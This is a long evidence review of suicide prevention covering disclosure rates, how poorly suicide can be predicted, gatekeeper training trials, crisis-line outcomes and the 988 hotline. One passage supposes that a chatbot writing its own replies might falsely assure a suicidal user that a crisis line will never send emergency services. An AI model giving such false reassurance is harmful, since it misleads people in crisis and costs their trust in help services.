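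Explicit wording in an ad seems to draw more clicks when it matches what the person searched for. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared Australian ads with and without explicit references to suicide. Among people who searched for general distress, the explicit ads had a lower click rate than the others (2.8% versus 5.1%). Among people looking for help with suicidal thoughts, the explicit ads had a higher click rate (8.9% versus 6.3%). The two sets of ads ran five months apart and were not randomized, so something other than the wording could have contributed to these differences.

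### What carries over to chatbots

These studies give chatbot companies little reason to assume that displaying a hotline number leads to a call. Results range from no reported contact in the ResourceBot follow-up surveys to 78% reported use of resources in the later Koko trial, and the studies counted different people and different actions. They don't provide a follow-through rate for the chain from disclosure to help, so the 10% in the earlier worked example is still a guess.

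A conversation about barriers might help people even though fixed messages have shown weak results. The Dutch trial offered six reasons for not calling, and about one in ten of those who finished chose "other". Unlike a web page, a chatbot could let that person explain, ask a further question and return to the subject later. Few chatbots do this yet. Even GLM 5.3, which asked about barriers most often in Nepal and colleagues' test, did so in only about 12% of its replies after a user had refused help.

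But people could be less likely to follow a referral from a chatbot than one from a helpline's website, even if the chatbot's is more persuasive. More than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat. A chatbot lets people do that, and a user who feels better after ten more minutes of conversation may see less reason to contact a person. People who visit a helpline's website have also already taken a step toward human help, while someone using ChatGPT may not have intended to seek it.

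A chatbot that talks freely with users may also falsely reassure them. Koko's researchers could check every sentence about police involvement before any user read it, but a chatbot that writes its own replies might tell a user that a crisis line will never send emergency services. A user who called and then met the police might not trust the chatbot or the crisis line again. A company could reduce this risk by letting the chatbot discuss the user's worries freely but having it take its facts about each crisis line from a checked text.

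A live transfer changes what the user has to do more than new wording does, because the user no longer has to leave the chat, find a service and explain everything again. It might help people who are willing to talk but too overwhelmed to start. It would do less for someone who thinks a counselor cannot help, which was the most common objection in the ResourceBot study. A trial could give every consenting user a referral, randomly assigning each to a hotline number, a button that opens a text line, or an offer to bring a counselor into the chat, with or without a question about what is holding them back.

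Such a trial would need few users by a chatbot company's standards. If 10% of people normally reached a counselor, about 3,800 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent implies that ChatGPT has about enough such users in an hour to fill both groups, though many of them would not agree to take part. The crisis line could tell the company how many conversations with a counselor began in each group, without revealing what anyone said, so the trial would not have to rely on clicks or participants' memories.

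## Whether other people notice, and whether training helps them

A friend who notices that someone is in crisis can act without waiting for them to press a button or call a helpline. But people, like software, miss crises and raise false alarms.

### How many people tell someone

The broadest estimate comes from *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 94 studies with just over a million participants. All the participants had thought about, planned or attempted suicide, and some had died. On average, 45.9% had told another person. Results varied so much that the figure in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 12% to 82%. Removing outliers narrowed that range to 36% to 56% but left only 33 of the 94 studies, so the wider range is a better guide to how much disclosure varies between groups.

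People who died by suicide were less likely to have told anyone than people in community samples. One of the researchers wrote in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone* that there was no documented evidence that close to 60% of those who died had told someone. The true share who told nobody may be lower, because some friends may never have mentioned the conversation to investigators. Only an estimated 38% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior in the past month had told anyone. Disclosure was more common in studies that covered a longer period, so some friends probably hear about a crisis only after it has passed.

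Young people in treatment seem more open. In *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, a study of 100 adolescents, 57 of the 76 who had ever had suicidal thoughts (75%) said they had told at least one person. But many of them may have entered treatment because they told someone, so the figure is probably too high for teenagers in general.

Parents of younger children often do not know that their child has suicidal thoughts. *Prevalence of suicidal ideation and self-harm behaviours in children* (Geoffroy, Bouchard and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of children aged 12 and younger. According to a summary by The Mental Elf, 10.9% of children reported suicidal thoughts when researchers interviewed them alone, but the figure was 4.7% when researchers relied on parents' reports. The gap is large, though the figures come from different studies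 and so don't show exactly how many cases parents missed. When a parent was in the room, 10.4% of children still reported suicidal thoughts, which suggests that many children will answer honestly in front of a parent if somebody asks.

### Denial to clinicians

Many people who die by suicide have seen a health professional not long before. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* cites a review of ten studies in which about 71% of people under 25 who died by suicide had contact with primary care in the year before. The review did not give the reasons for this contact, and a doctor treating a sore throat may have had no reason to ask about suicide.

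People who go on to attempt suicide may deny suicidal thoughts even when a clinician asks about them. *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) examined the hospital charts of 76 patients who died or were left in a vegetative state after attempting suicide in hospital or soon after discharge. For 50 of these patients, the chart recorded what they had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of the 50 had denied having any. Staff wrote these notes before they knew the outcome, so hindsight did not bias them. However, the study had no comparison group, and many patients who survive also deny suicidal thoughts, so a denial is not itself a warning sign.

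Joseph Obegi, a clinical psychologist, later reviewed 22 studies published between 2000 and 2021 and found a lower rate of denial. Roughly half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the preceding week or month, as had about 30% of those who attempted it, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Busch and colleagues' higher figure comes from psychiatric inpatients, who may have had more reason to say they were well, such as wanting to go home.

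Some people disclose suicidal thoughts in writing but deny them aloud. In one study that Obegi reviewed, nearly 60% of those who had reported such thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have been telling the truth both times, since suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. But Obegi thinks the way clinicians ask is also to blame. Patients fear shame, hospitalization and accusations of seeking attention, and clinicians often respond to a disclosure by going straight to a risk assessment. Obegi would first ask what is causing the person so much pain.

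*Are you having thoughts of suicide?* surveyed 306 students who had experienced suicidal thoughts at some point. More than a third said nobody had ever asked them about such thoughts. Worry about stigma was the most common reason students gave for not answering accurately. Wanting emotional support and wanting to be understood made it easier to be honest. A friend may be well placed to offer support and understanding, but the students said they had been most accurate with mental-health professionals.

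### How well anyone can predict suicide

Admitting to suicidal thoughts is a poor guide to whether a person will die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies to test how well expressed suicidal thoughts predict later suicide. The sensitivity was 41%, so about 59% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts when assessed. Some may have been hiding them. Others may have developed them later, since the studies that followed people over time did so for an average of nine years.

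The test was even less sensitive outside psychiatric care, where its sensitivity was 22% and its specificity 96%. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 people in this group die by suicide during the years of follow-up. The test would identify 11 of them, miss 39, and wrongly flag about 4,000 others. Its positive predictive value would be about 0.3%, which matches the figure McHugh and colleagues found outside psychiatric care. Their figure for psychiatric patients was 3.9%. Neither figure can be compared with the 12% calculated earlier for a chatbot's detector, because the detector looks for people in danger now, most of whom will not die by suicide.

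Other warning signs do little better. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. No broad category of risk factor predicted much better than the others. But the studies rarely looked at several factors together, and they followed people for almost ten years on average. They are therefore weak evidence on whether someone who knows a person well can tell that the person is in danger on a particular night.

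Franklin and colleagues suggested that machine learning, in which software finds patterns across many factors at once, might do better. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of such software and judged it too inaccurate either to screen people or to decide who gets treatment. Its positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high-risk who later self-harmed or died by suicide, was between 6% and 17%, depending on the outcome and study design. Questionnaire-based risk scales are no better. In an earlier review, Carter, Milner and colleagues found that about 5.5% of people whom the scales rated high-risk later died by suicide.

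Other researchers are more hopeful. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and identified five that predicted well in tests on new groups of people. The usual measure was the C index, the probability that a model gives a higher score to someone who later has the predicted outcome than to someone who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and the median in tests on new groups was 0.81. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new groups, and all the studies that developed a model were at high risk of bias.

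Both reviews can be right, because a model may rank people fairly well and still produce mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare. Spittal and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag someone as high-risk if they have the outcome than if they do not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population and 66% for repeat self-harm among people who have just left the hospital after harming themselves.

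The practical disagreement is over how to allocate care. Spittal and colleagues want everyone treated in a hospital for self-harm to have their needs assessed and receive effective aftercare, whatever their risk score. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe an opposing view, that services with limited resources have to prioritize patients somehow and currently rely on clinicians' unaided judgment. That argument is serious within a hospital but much weaker for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, where almost none of the people predicted to die by suicide would do so.

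### Why a friend does not need a forecast

Clinicians need some kind of forecast to ration hospital beds or to justify holding a patient against their will, but a friend does not need one to ask what is wrong and stay for the evening. If the person was never going to attempt suicide, the friend has lost an evening and the person has had company during a bad time. Because a false alarm does so little harm, a friend can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a company would need before calling the police.

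Matthew Large, a psychiatrist who worked with McHugh on the meta-analysis, told Neuroscience News that bereaved relatives who had been unaware of the danger were not to blame (*Suicide Can’t Be Predicted by Asking About Suicidal Thoughts*). He said that even someone whose family knew they were suicidal was unlikely to die. This also makes a friend's help hard to evaluate, because most people whom a friend sits with would have survived anyway and the friend will never know whether their help made a difference.

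Poor prediction still makes it hard for the friend to decide whether to leave. Busch and colleagues found that patients' symptoms fluctuated during the last week of their lives, often easing briefly before returning, so a friend who judges by how calm someone seems at midnight may leave too early. It is safer to make the surroundings more secure before leaving and to arrange for somebody else to come or call the next day.

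Watching someone closely does not guarantee their safety either. Of the 45 patients for whom Busch and colleagues had information on precautions, about half were under frequent checks or one-to-one observation, or had been with staff shortly before. Another 13 were under no precautions. These figures do not show that observation is useless, because the study included only patients for whom protection had failed, not those whom observation had kept safe.

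### Question, persuade, refer

QPR, a well-known gatekeeper training, teaches common warning signs and three steps. The trainee first asks the person directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If they are, the trainee listens and tries to persuade them to accept help, which includes finding out what has stopped them from seeking it. The trainee then connects them with a professional or a service, ideally by going along or making the call together.

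The last step matters because a promise to stay safe offers little protection. Busch and colleagues found that 28% of the patients in their study had an agreement with staff not to harm themselves. They do not rule out that such agreements help some patients, but conclude that staff cannot rely on them.

Nepal and colleagues compared 17 chatbots with principles from gatekeeper training. No chatbot did all four of the things they looked for, which were to keep recommending help, ask what stood in the way of getting it, attend to the user's safety, and be clear about its own limits. This does not show that a trained teacher or friend would do all four.

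Training reliably increases people's knowledge and confidence, but it is less certain to change what they do. *Randomized Trial of a Gatekeeper Program for Suicide Prevention* (Wyman et al., 2008) reports a trial that followed 249 staff in 32 American schools for about a year. QPR training moderately increased what staff said they knew and greatly increased their confidence, but these gains alone were not enough to make staff identify more suicidal students. Identification increased most among staff who were already talking to students about distress. The researchers also surveyed about 2,000 students. Those who had attempted suicide were less likely than others to favor talking to adults about distress, so trained staff may still not hear from the students most at risk.

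More recent evidence on behavior is somewhat better. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of gatekeeper programs that found changes in trainees' behavior, such as how often or how they intervened. Behavior is closer to what matters than a score on a knowledge test. But a trainee may step in more often without preventing any suicide attempts, so researchers also have to measure what happens to the people the trainees are supposed to help.

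### The SEYLE trial

The largest test of this kind in European schools was Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE), reported in 2015 in *School-based suicide prevention programmes*. Danuta Wasserman and colleagues recruited 11,110 pupils, most of them 14 or 15, from 168 schools in ten countries, and randomly assigned each school to one of four groups. The main outcome was the number of pupils who reported a suicide attempt during the following year.

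In the teacher-training group, staff received QPR training through a two-hour interactive lecture and an hour of role-play, according to *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing*. The student-education group received Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM). *Investigating the effectiveness of three school based interventions for preventing psychotic experiences*, a later analysis of SEYLE data, describes YAM as a program of interactive lectures, role-play, workshops, posters and a 32-page booklet. In the screening group, pupils filled in a questionnaire. Mental-health professionals assessed those whose answers suggested a risk and referred them to care if necessary. The control schools only put up educational posters.

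| Group | Schools | Pupils | New suicide attempts by 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Teacher training (QPR) | 40 | 2,692 | No significant difference from control |
| Student education (YAM) | 45 | 2,721 | 0.70% of pupils, about half the odds in the control group |
| Professional screening | 43 | 2,764 | No significant difference from control |
| Control (posters) | 40 | 2,933 | 1.51% of pupils |

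None of the three programs had a detectable effect on attempts after three months. At 12 months, 14 pupils in the YAM group and 34 in the control group reported a new attempt (odds ratio 0.45, uncertainty range 0.24 to 0.85). That is roughly one fewer pupil reporting an attempt for every 120 in the program. Severe suicidal thoughts were also about half as common in the YAM group. No pupil in any group died by suicide.

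The disappointing result for teacher training does not prove that QPR has no effect, because attempts were rare and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The analysis also excluded pupils who had ever attempted suicide or had recently had severe suicidal thoughts, so it tested whether the programs prevented new crises and provides little evidence on whether a trained teacher helps a pupil already in crisis.

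YAM's success is also only indirect evidence that other people notice a crisis. Pupils may have become better at spotting a friend in trouble, but they may equally have learned to cope with stress or to seek help themselves, and the trial did not separate these explanations. National Elf Service's *Suicide prevention in schools* called the result good evidence for a program aimed at all pupils, but said it still needed to be replicated.

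A later trial in England was less encouraging. In *School-based intervention study examining universal approaches for depressive symptoms*, Deighton, Hayes and colleagues randomly assigned 153 schools to YAM, a teacher-led mental-health course called The Guide, or their usual lessons. The trial included 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14. After three to six months, YAM had not reduced depressive symptoms, and some schools had been unable to deliver it. The Guide slightly increased pupils' stated intention to seek help. But 9 to 12 months after the programs, pupils in both the YAM and The Guide groups had higher depression scores than those who had their usual lessons.

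These results do not directly contradict SEYLE, because suicide attempts were not the main outcome and a program could prevent attempts without lowering depression scores. But they show that schools cannot assume it is harmless to teach a whole year group about mental health. Deighton and colleagues recommend investigating possible negative effects before more English schools adopt either program.

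### Whether asking does harm

The English results concern weeks of lessons for everyone, rather than directly asking someone who seems to be in trouble. Experiments on asking about suicide are more reassuring. In the 2005 study of American high school students mentioned earlier, Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 students a survey that either did or did not include questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide reported having had suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students with depression or a past suicide attempt, who might seem the most likely to be hurt by such questions, were no worse off for being asked.

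*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues, found that suicidal thoughts declined slightly after people took part in studies that raised the subject. This is good reason to ask a friend directly about suicide.

These studies mostly tested questions that researchers had worded carefully, often with support available, so they don't show that every conversation will go well. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and is met with anger or panic may be less willing to tell the next person. Maria Oquendo, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Psychiatric News that safety planning can help build rapport because the clinician spends time talking through what led up to the suicidal thoughts. A friend can do a simpler version by listening first and then working out the next step with the person.

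### What relatives can see when the disclosure is in a chat

Families sometimes hear a clear statement of suicidal thoughts and do not recognize how serious it is. *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide* reports interviews with relatives of men who had died by suicide. Five relatives had heard the man speak directly of suicidal thoughts, three had heard only indirect remarks, and seven said he had never mentioned suicide. One relative who had heard direct statements said, "I never took it 100 percent seriously." Another had attributed such remarks to the family's dark sense of humor. Training might have helped these relatives, but not the seven who had heard no mention of suicide.

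Some people write about their suicidal thoughts where relatives do not see them. *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims* reports that at least 13 girls who died had explicitly described suicidal thoughts or intent in diaries, online posts, stories or drawings. Some had written to strangers. Such writing was rare among the boys, and families found two boys' notes only after the boys had died.

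A private chat with an AI chatbot can hide even more, because no friend or stranger reads it. Disclosure in general is more common in writing online than in speech, so people may well tell a chatbot things they do not tell relatives. The pooled estimate of 45.9% dates from 2023, too early to show whether people now tell their friends less because they can tell a chatbot. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who ask chatbots for emotional advice do not tell anyone they do so.

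Relatives may still see changes in behavior. In the week before their suicide attempts, 79% of the patients in Busch and colleagues' study showed severe anxiety or agitation, such as pacing, wringing their hands or being unable to rest. Relatives can see these signs without reading a chat log, but the signs are also common among people who are not suicidal, and the patients in the study were already ill enough to be in a hospital. Sophie Rottenberg's parents knew that she was depressed but not what she was telling ChatGPT. An alert from the company can give relatives this missing information, but the conversation that follows may still go badly.

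A relative who has received no alert can still ask the person about suicidal thoughts and whether they have been confiding in a chatbot. An answer of no may be true only for that day, or may be what the person feels able to say. The relative can ask again later in the week and offer company in the meantime, even if the person has said no.

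## Evidence on crisis lines and follow-up contact

People with no relative or friend nearby, or none they want to tell, can still reach a trained stranger through a crisis line. Researchers know a good deal about how callers feel when they hang up, less about how they fare in the following weeks, and least about whether crisis lines prevent deaths.

### Change during the conversation

Spahn and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of services that adults with suicidal thoughts can use without a referral or a long wait, including nine studies of phone lines and seven of text-based services. When people talked or wrote to a counselor, their distress or suicidal thoughts usually eased by the end. In a survey of 13,130 users of an American crisis chat, for example, 45% of those who had been suicidal felt less so afterwards. Results were worse for a moderated Dutch forum where people with suicidal thoughts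 supported one another. About 35% of the users surveyed felt better, 12% felt worse and the rest noticed no change.

Outside listeners tend to notice less improvement than callers report. For *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle had researchers listen to 617 calls at two suicide prevention centers. Suicidal urgency fell in 27% of the calls and depressed mood eased in 14%. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a Dutch study, cites another evaluation in which urgency fell for 16% of users, stayed the same for 76% and seemed to rise for 8%. Listeners may miss relief that callers don't express, and callers may overstate their improvement because the person they spoke to was kind.

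Most studies in Spahn and colleagues' review measured outcomes only until the conversation ended, although suicidal thoughts can return within hours. The review did not formally grade the studies' quality.

Few of the studies had a control group. The review includes four randomized trials, but they tested websites, articles and on-screen messages. None compared suicidal people who reached a counselor with similar people who did not, because researchers can hardly leave suicidal callers unanswered for an experiment. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, since people tend to call at their worst moment and that moment usually passes. In one of the four trials, for example, suicidal thoughts declined among men who were sent to a website about depression and suicide, but there was no significant difference between them and the men who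 never got the link.

### Training and staffing

Researchers can still randomize how counselors work. In 2008 and 2009, Gould and colleagues studied Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course for counselors, at 17 centers in the American network that later became 988. Centers received the training in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people.

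According to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counselors were more likely to feel less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call than callers who spoke to counselors without that training. The trained counselors kept callers on the phone longer and talked more about callers' reasons for living and the friends or relatives who might help. This is some of the best evidence that counselors themselves make a difference, because time alone would have helped both groups equally.

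Counselors who received the training were no more thorough than others in assessing risk. Both groups too often failed to ask about things like past attempts or current plans, so having a human on the line doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask. The VERA-MH test showed a similar weakness in chatbots.

A smaller European trial randomly assigned 71 trainee counselors to a listening-skills course or a waiting list. *Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills* reports that the trained group listened better in a simulated call with an actor. The trial doesn't show whether real callers benefited.

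Helpline workers do not seem to need a professional degree. Mishara, Daigle and colleagues compared volunteers with paid professionals in two studies, reported in *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help*. In Quebec, they found no significant differences in callers' suicidal urgency or depression, or in what callers did over the following week. In the United States, they monitored 1,431 calls and found that centers staffed entirely by volunteers assessed risk more often and showed more empathy. The American centers may have differed in other ways, such as how they chose and supervised people, so this result doesn't show that volunteers are better. But a chatbot company that wanted to pay for human support could probably expand a well-trained volunteer service without hiring a clinician for every conversation.

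### What callers do and say afterwards

Counselors often end a call by referring the caller to longer-term care. Spahn and colleagues report that, in a 2012 study of 376 callers to the American line, 44% of those referred went on to use mental-health care. The study's abstract, in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, gives about 50%. By either figure, around half of those referred got no further care, even though a person had made the referral. Barriers included lack of health insurance and callers' own views of mental-health problems.

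When a crisis service makes a follow-up call, the person in distress doesn't have to make the next contact. Gould and colleagues studied 550 people who received follow-up calls from crisis centers after a suicidal crisis. About 79% of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and about 90% said it had kept them safe.

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they had called the Lifeline. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least "a little" to stop them from killing themselves, but 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call.

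Such answers are sincere, but nobody can observe what the callers would have done if the line had been busy. In the same interviews, 111 people said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Given the totals, at least 57 of them must also have said that the call stopped them from killing themselves. They may have meant that it kept a bad night from getting worse, which is valuable but different from preventing a death.

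The interviews also missed some of the people who may have fared worst. Counselors did not invite callers who needed emergency services. The researchers could not reach 141 of the 620 eligible people they tried to interview, and the interviews excluded anyone who had died. People who regretted calling also had less reason to take part.

Comparisons among the callers are more informative, though still uncertain. Those who felt that the counselor had listened, worked with them on their problems and taken their safety seriously were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. A good conversation may have had a lasting effect, or people who recovered may have remembered the counselor more favorably. Referrals to mental-health services were not significantly related to any of the outcomes Gould and colleagues measured. Callers who got referrals may have been more unwell, but the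 result is another reason not to treat a referral as a success in itself.

Crisis services can also support the people around someone who won't call. Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which 131 relatives and friends of suicidal men received information, phone support or a rapid referral for the man. They later reported that the men had fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts. But the study compared four kinds of support without a group that received none, and it relied on what relatives and friends could see. Such support seems promising for people who receive an alert from a chatbot company and don't know what to do next.

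### Safety planning with follow-up calls

Stronger evidence for follow-up comes from hospitals. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. At five of them, staff helped patients write a safety plan before discharge and phoned them at least twice afterwards to check their risk, revise the plan and encourage them to start treatment. The other four provided usual care.

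Over six months, 3.0% of the patients who got the plan and the calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of the others. That is about one fewer patient with suicidal behavior for every 44 treated. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio was wide (0.33 to 0.95), so the true benefit could be small or very large. Patients in the follow-up group also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental-health appointment.

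This outcome is much closer to what matters than a caller's mood at the end of a call. But the researchers did not randomly assign hospitals or patients, so the five departments may have differed from the other four in ways that affected the result. The study also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the plan and how much from the phone calls. We therefore can't assume the same result for a chatbot that helps someone fill in a safety plan when nobody phones that person later in the week.

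Safety planning may not work as well on a crisis line as in a hospital. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, write that most research on safety planning comes from settings where clinician and patient already know each other, and that evidence from crisis lines is lacking. They surveyed 97 staff members, who rated the method highly, and interviewed 28 of them. Some found it hard to connect with callers by phone, or felt they could do little about problems such as housing in one short call. Others said that callers grew nervous when the plan reached emergency procedures, because the callers took "emergency" to mean the hospital.

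Gould and colleagues' interviews with 437 callers also give reason for caution. About two-thirds of callers had made a plan with the counselor for any future crisis. Of these, 73.4% said the call had done "a lot" to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of the others, but they were not significantly less likely to have had suicidal thoughts again. A safety plan is meant to help people get through such thoughts safely, so it might still protect someone whose thoughts return, but the interviews did not test this.

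### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

The United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988 in July 2022 and spent about $1.5 billion expanding the service. In April 2026, Vishal Patel, Michael Liu and Anupam Jena published a research letter in JAMA on suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 after the change. The Associated Press story *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) incorrectly gives the age range as 15 to 23.

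AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes how researchers fitted a statistical model to the long-term trend and seasonal variation in death records from January 1999 up to the launch. They used it to forecast how many young people would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if the earlier pattern had continued. The forecast was 39,901 deaths and the actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11%.

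They then made several comparisons to see whether 988 was a likely cause.

| Group | Rise in answered calls per month | Suicide deaths compared with forecast | Uncertainty range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | Not given | 11.0% lower | 8.7% to 13.1% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where calls rose most | 146.2% | 18.2% lower | 15.2% to 21.1% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where calls rose least | 23.6% | 10.6% lower | 7.9% to 13.2% |
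| Ages 65 and over, whole country | Not given | 4.5% lower | 1.8% to 7.1% |

Older adults use 988 less than younger people do, so a smaller drop in suicide among them is consistent with the line having helped. The researchers also found no similar fall in youth suicide in England, which had not changed its national crisis line, and no significant change in American cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect. Leaving the pandemic years out of the forecast did not change the overall result.

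The state comparison suggests that much of the national drop in deaths could have had causes other than 988. Deaths were 10.6% below the forecast even in states where calls had risen by less than a quarter. A straight line through the two groups of states implies that a state with no rise in calls would still have had about 9% fewer deaths than expected. This estimate is crude because it rests on only two points, and 988 may have helped in ways that call numbers don't measure, such as through texts or publicity.

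One of those causes may be the end of the pandemic. Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, mentioned the optimism of that time in *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, a New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted. New prevention programs were also starting in schools and faith communities. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental-health policy researcher, pointed out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states where many more people called may also have invested in other mental-health services.

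The forecast is another weak point because it depended on the earlier pattern continuing. The suicide rate in this age group had risen from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022. If the rise was about to level off anyway, the forecast was too high and the estimated benefit too large. Patel also said in Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) that the effect looked slight across all ages, and that the larger drop appeared when the team broke the data down by age. Young adults were a reasonable group to examine because they use 988 most, but a result found this way needs confirmation from a second study.

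If 988 caused an 11% reduction, it must also have reached many of the people at greatest risk. Unless the publicity helped people who never contacted the line, at least 11% of the young people who would otherwise have died must have contacted it, even if contact saved every one of them. If contact saved half of them, the share must have been 22%. That is possible, because suicidal people are much more likely to call than others, but no one has matched callers to death records to find out.

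A second study, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), reached a less hopeful conclusion. It compared states by how many calls their centers had failed to answer before 988. States with the most unanswered calls had the most to gain from the new funding, and they did start to answer more of their own calls. But suicide deaths did not fall detectably more there than elsewhere, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term reduction.

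Both studies could be right. Hansen and colleagues tested whether extra capacity saved lives in the states that gained most, so they could have missed a benefit that every state shared, such as having a number that is easier to remember. A benefit limited to young adults would also be harder to detect in deaths across all ages. Their evidence is stronger than the JAMA letter's on the narrower question of whether answering more calls locally reduces suicide, because they grouped states by a problem that existed before the launch, whereas the letter grouped them by a rise in calls that other state programs could have influenced.

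More recent totals don't show whether 988 has prevented deaths. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that suicide deaths declined modestly in 2024 and stayed about the same in provisional 2025 figures, while contacts with 988 kept rising. It is reasonable to think that 988 has prevented some deaths, but 4,372 is an estimate of how far deaths fell below a forecast, not a count of lives the line saved.

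### Unanswered calls and long waits

Some people who contact 988 never reach a counselor. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that counselors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, up from 83% in July 2022. That left about 46,000 of September's 460,264 calls unanswered, though some of those callers may have changed their minds or lost the connection. Answer rates ranged from 57% to 100% across states.

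The average monthly wait for a call never exceeded 39 seconds. For texts, the monthly average ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, and for web chats, from 27 seconds to more than four minutes. The longer waits matter because chatbot users may prefer texting to calling, and someone who has just had an instant reply from ChatGPT may give up before a counselor answers.

In *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues (2026) found that about 11% of callers in Nevada hung up before anyone answered, although the average wait was only 26 seconds.

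The network moves a call to a national backup center after about two minutes and a text after about five. The backup counselor can help with the crisis but may not know which local clinic is open or whether a mobile team can visit. The national centers work only in English, so people who ask for help in Spanish have no backup.

### Staffing, funding and uneven quality

In a 2025 survey that KFF cites, about three in four call centers reported staff shortages. State officials told GAO that the work is stressful and around the clock, and that the pay is often uncompetitive. Only 12 states have passed a phone fee to fund the service, while others depend on budgets that can change from year to year. The federal government has asked for $534.6 million for 2027 and expects 11 million contacts, which is about $49 a contact, not counting state money.

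Callers may also get very different help. Gould and colleagues interviewed people about calls they had made in 2020 and 2021. Roughly 70% of White, Black and multiracial callers said the call had helped "a lot", compared with 43% of Asian callers. Only 21 of those interviewed were Asian, so the exact gap is uncertain. In July 2025 the government closed 988's specialized service for young LGBTQ+ people, which had handled about 10% of contacts. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the Senate in April 2026 that officials were working to restore it.

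Some measures of quality are too easy to meet. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the American crisis line for veterans in which 84% ended favorably, meaning that the responder resolved the problem or referred the caller to a local provider. The review rated the study's risk of bias as high. Many chatbot tests also count a referral as a good outcome, which makes their results look better than they should.

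### Police and fear of forced treatment

Crisis lines sometimes send police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by a peer-support hotline for transgender people, describes a "pipeline" from hotlines to harmful interventions by police and psychiatric hospitals. Supporters of 988 reply that involuntary interventions are rare, and a 2024 white paper cited by Scientific American supports that claim. But if counselors sent emergency services in even 1% of the roughly eight million contacts in 2024, that would be 80,000 visits, though some of those people would have agreed to one.

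Good counseling may make some visits from emergency services unnecessary. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 callers whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk. Callers who engaged more with their counselor were more likely to work with them to reduce the danger without emergency services. Their counselors may have been better at winning cooperation, or these callers may have been more willing to accept help from the start.

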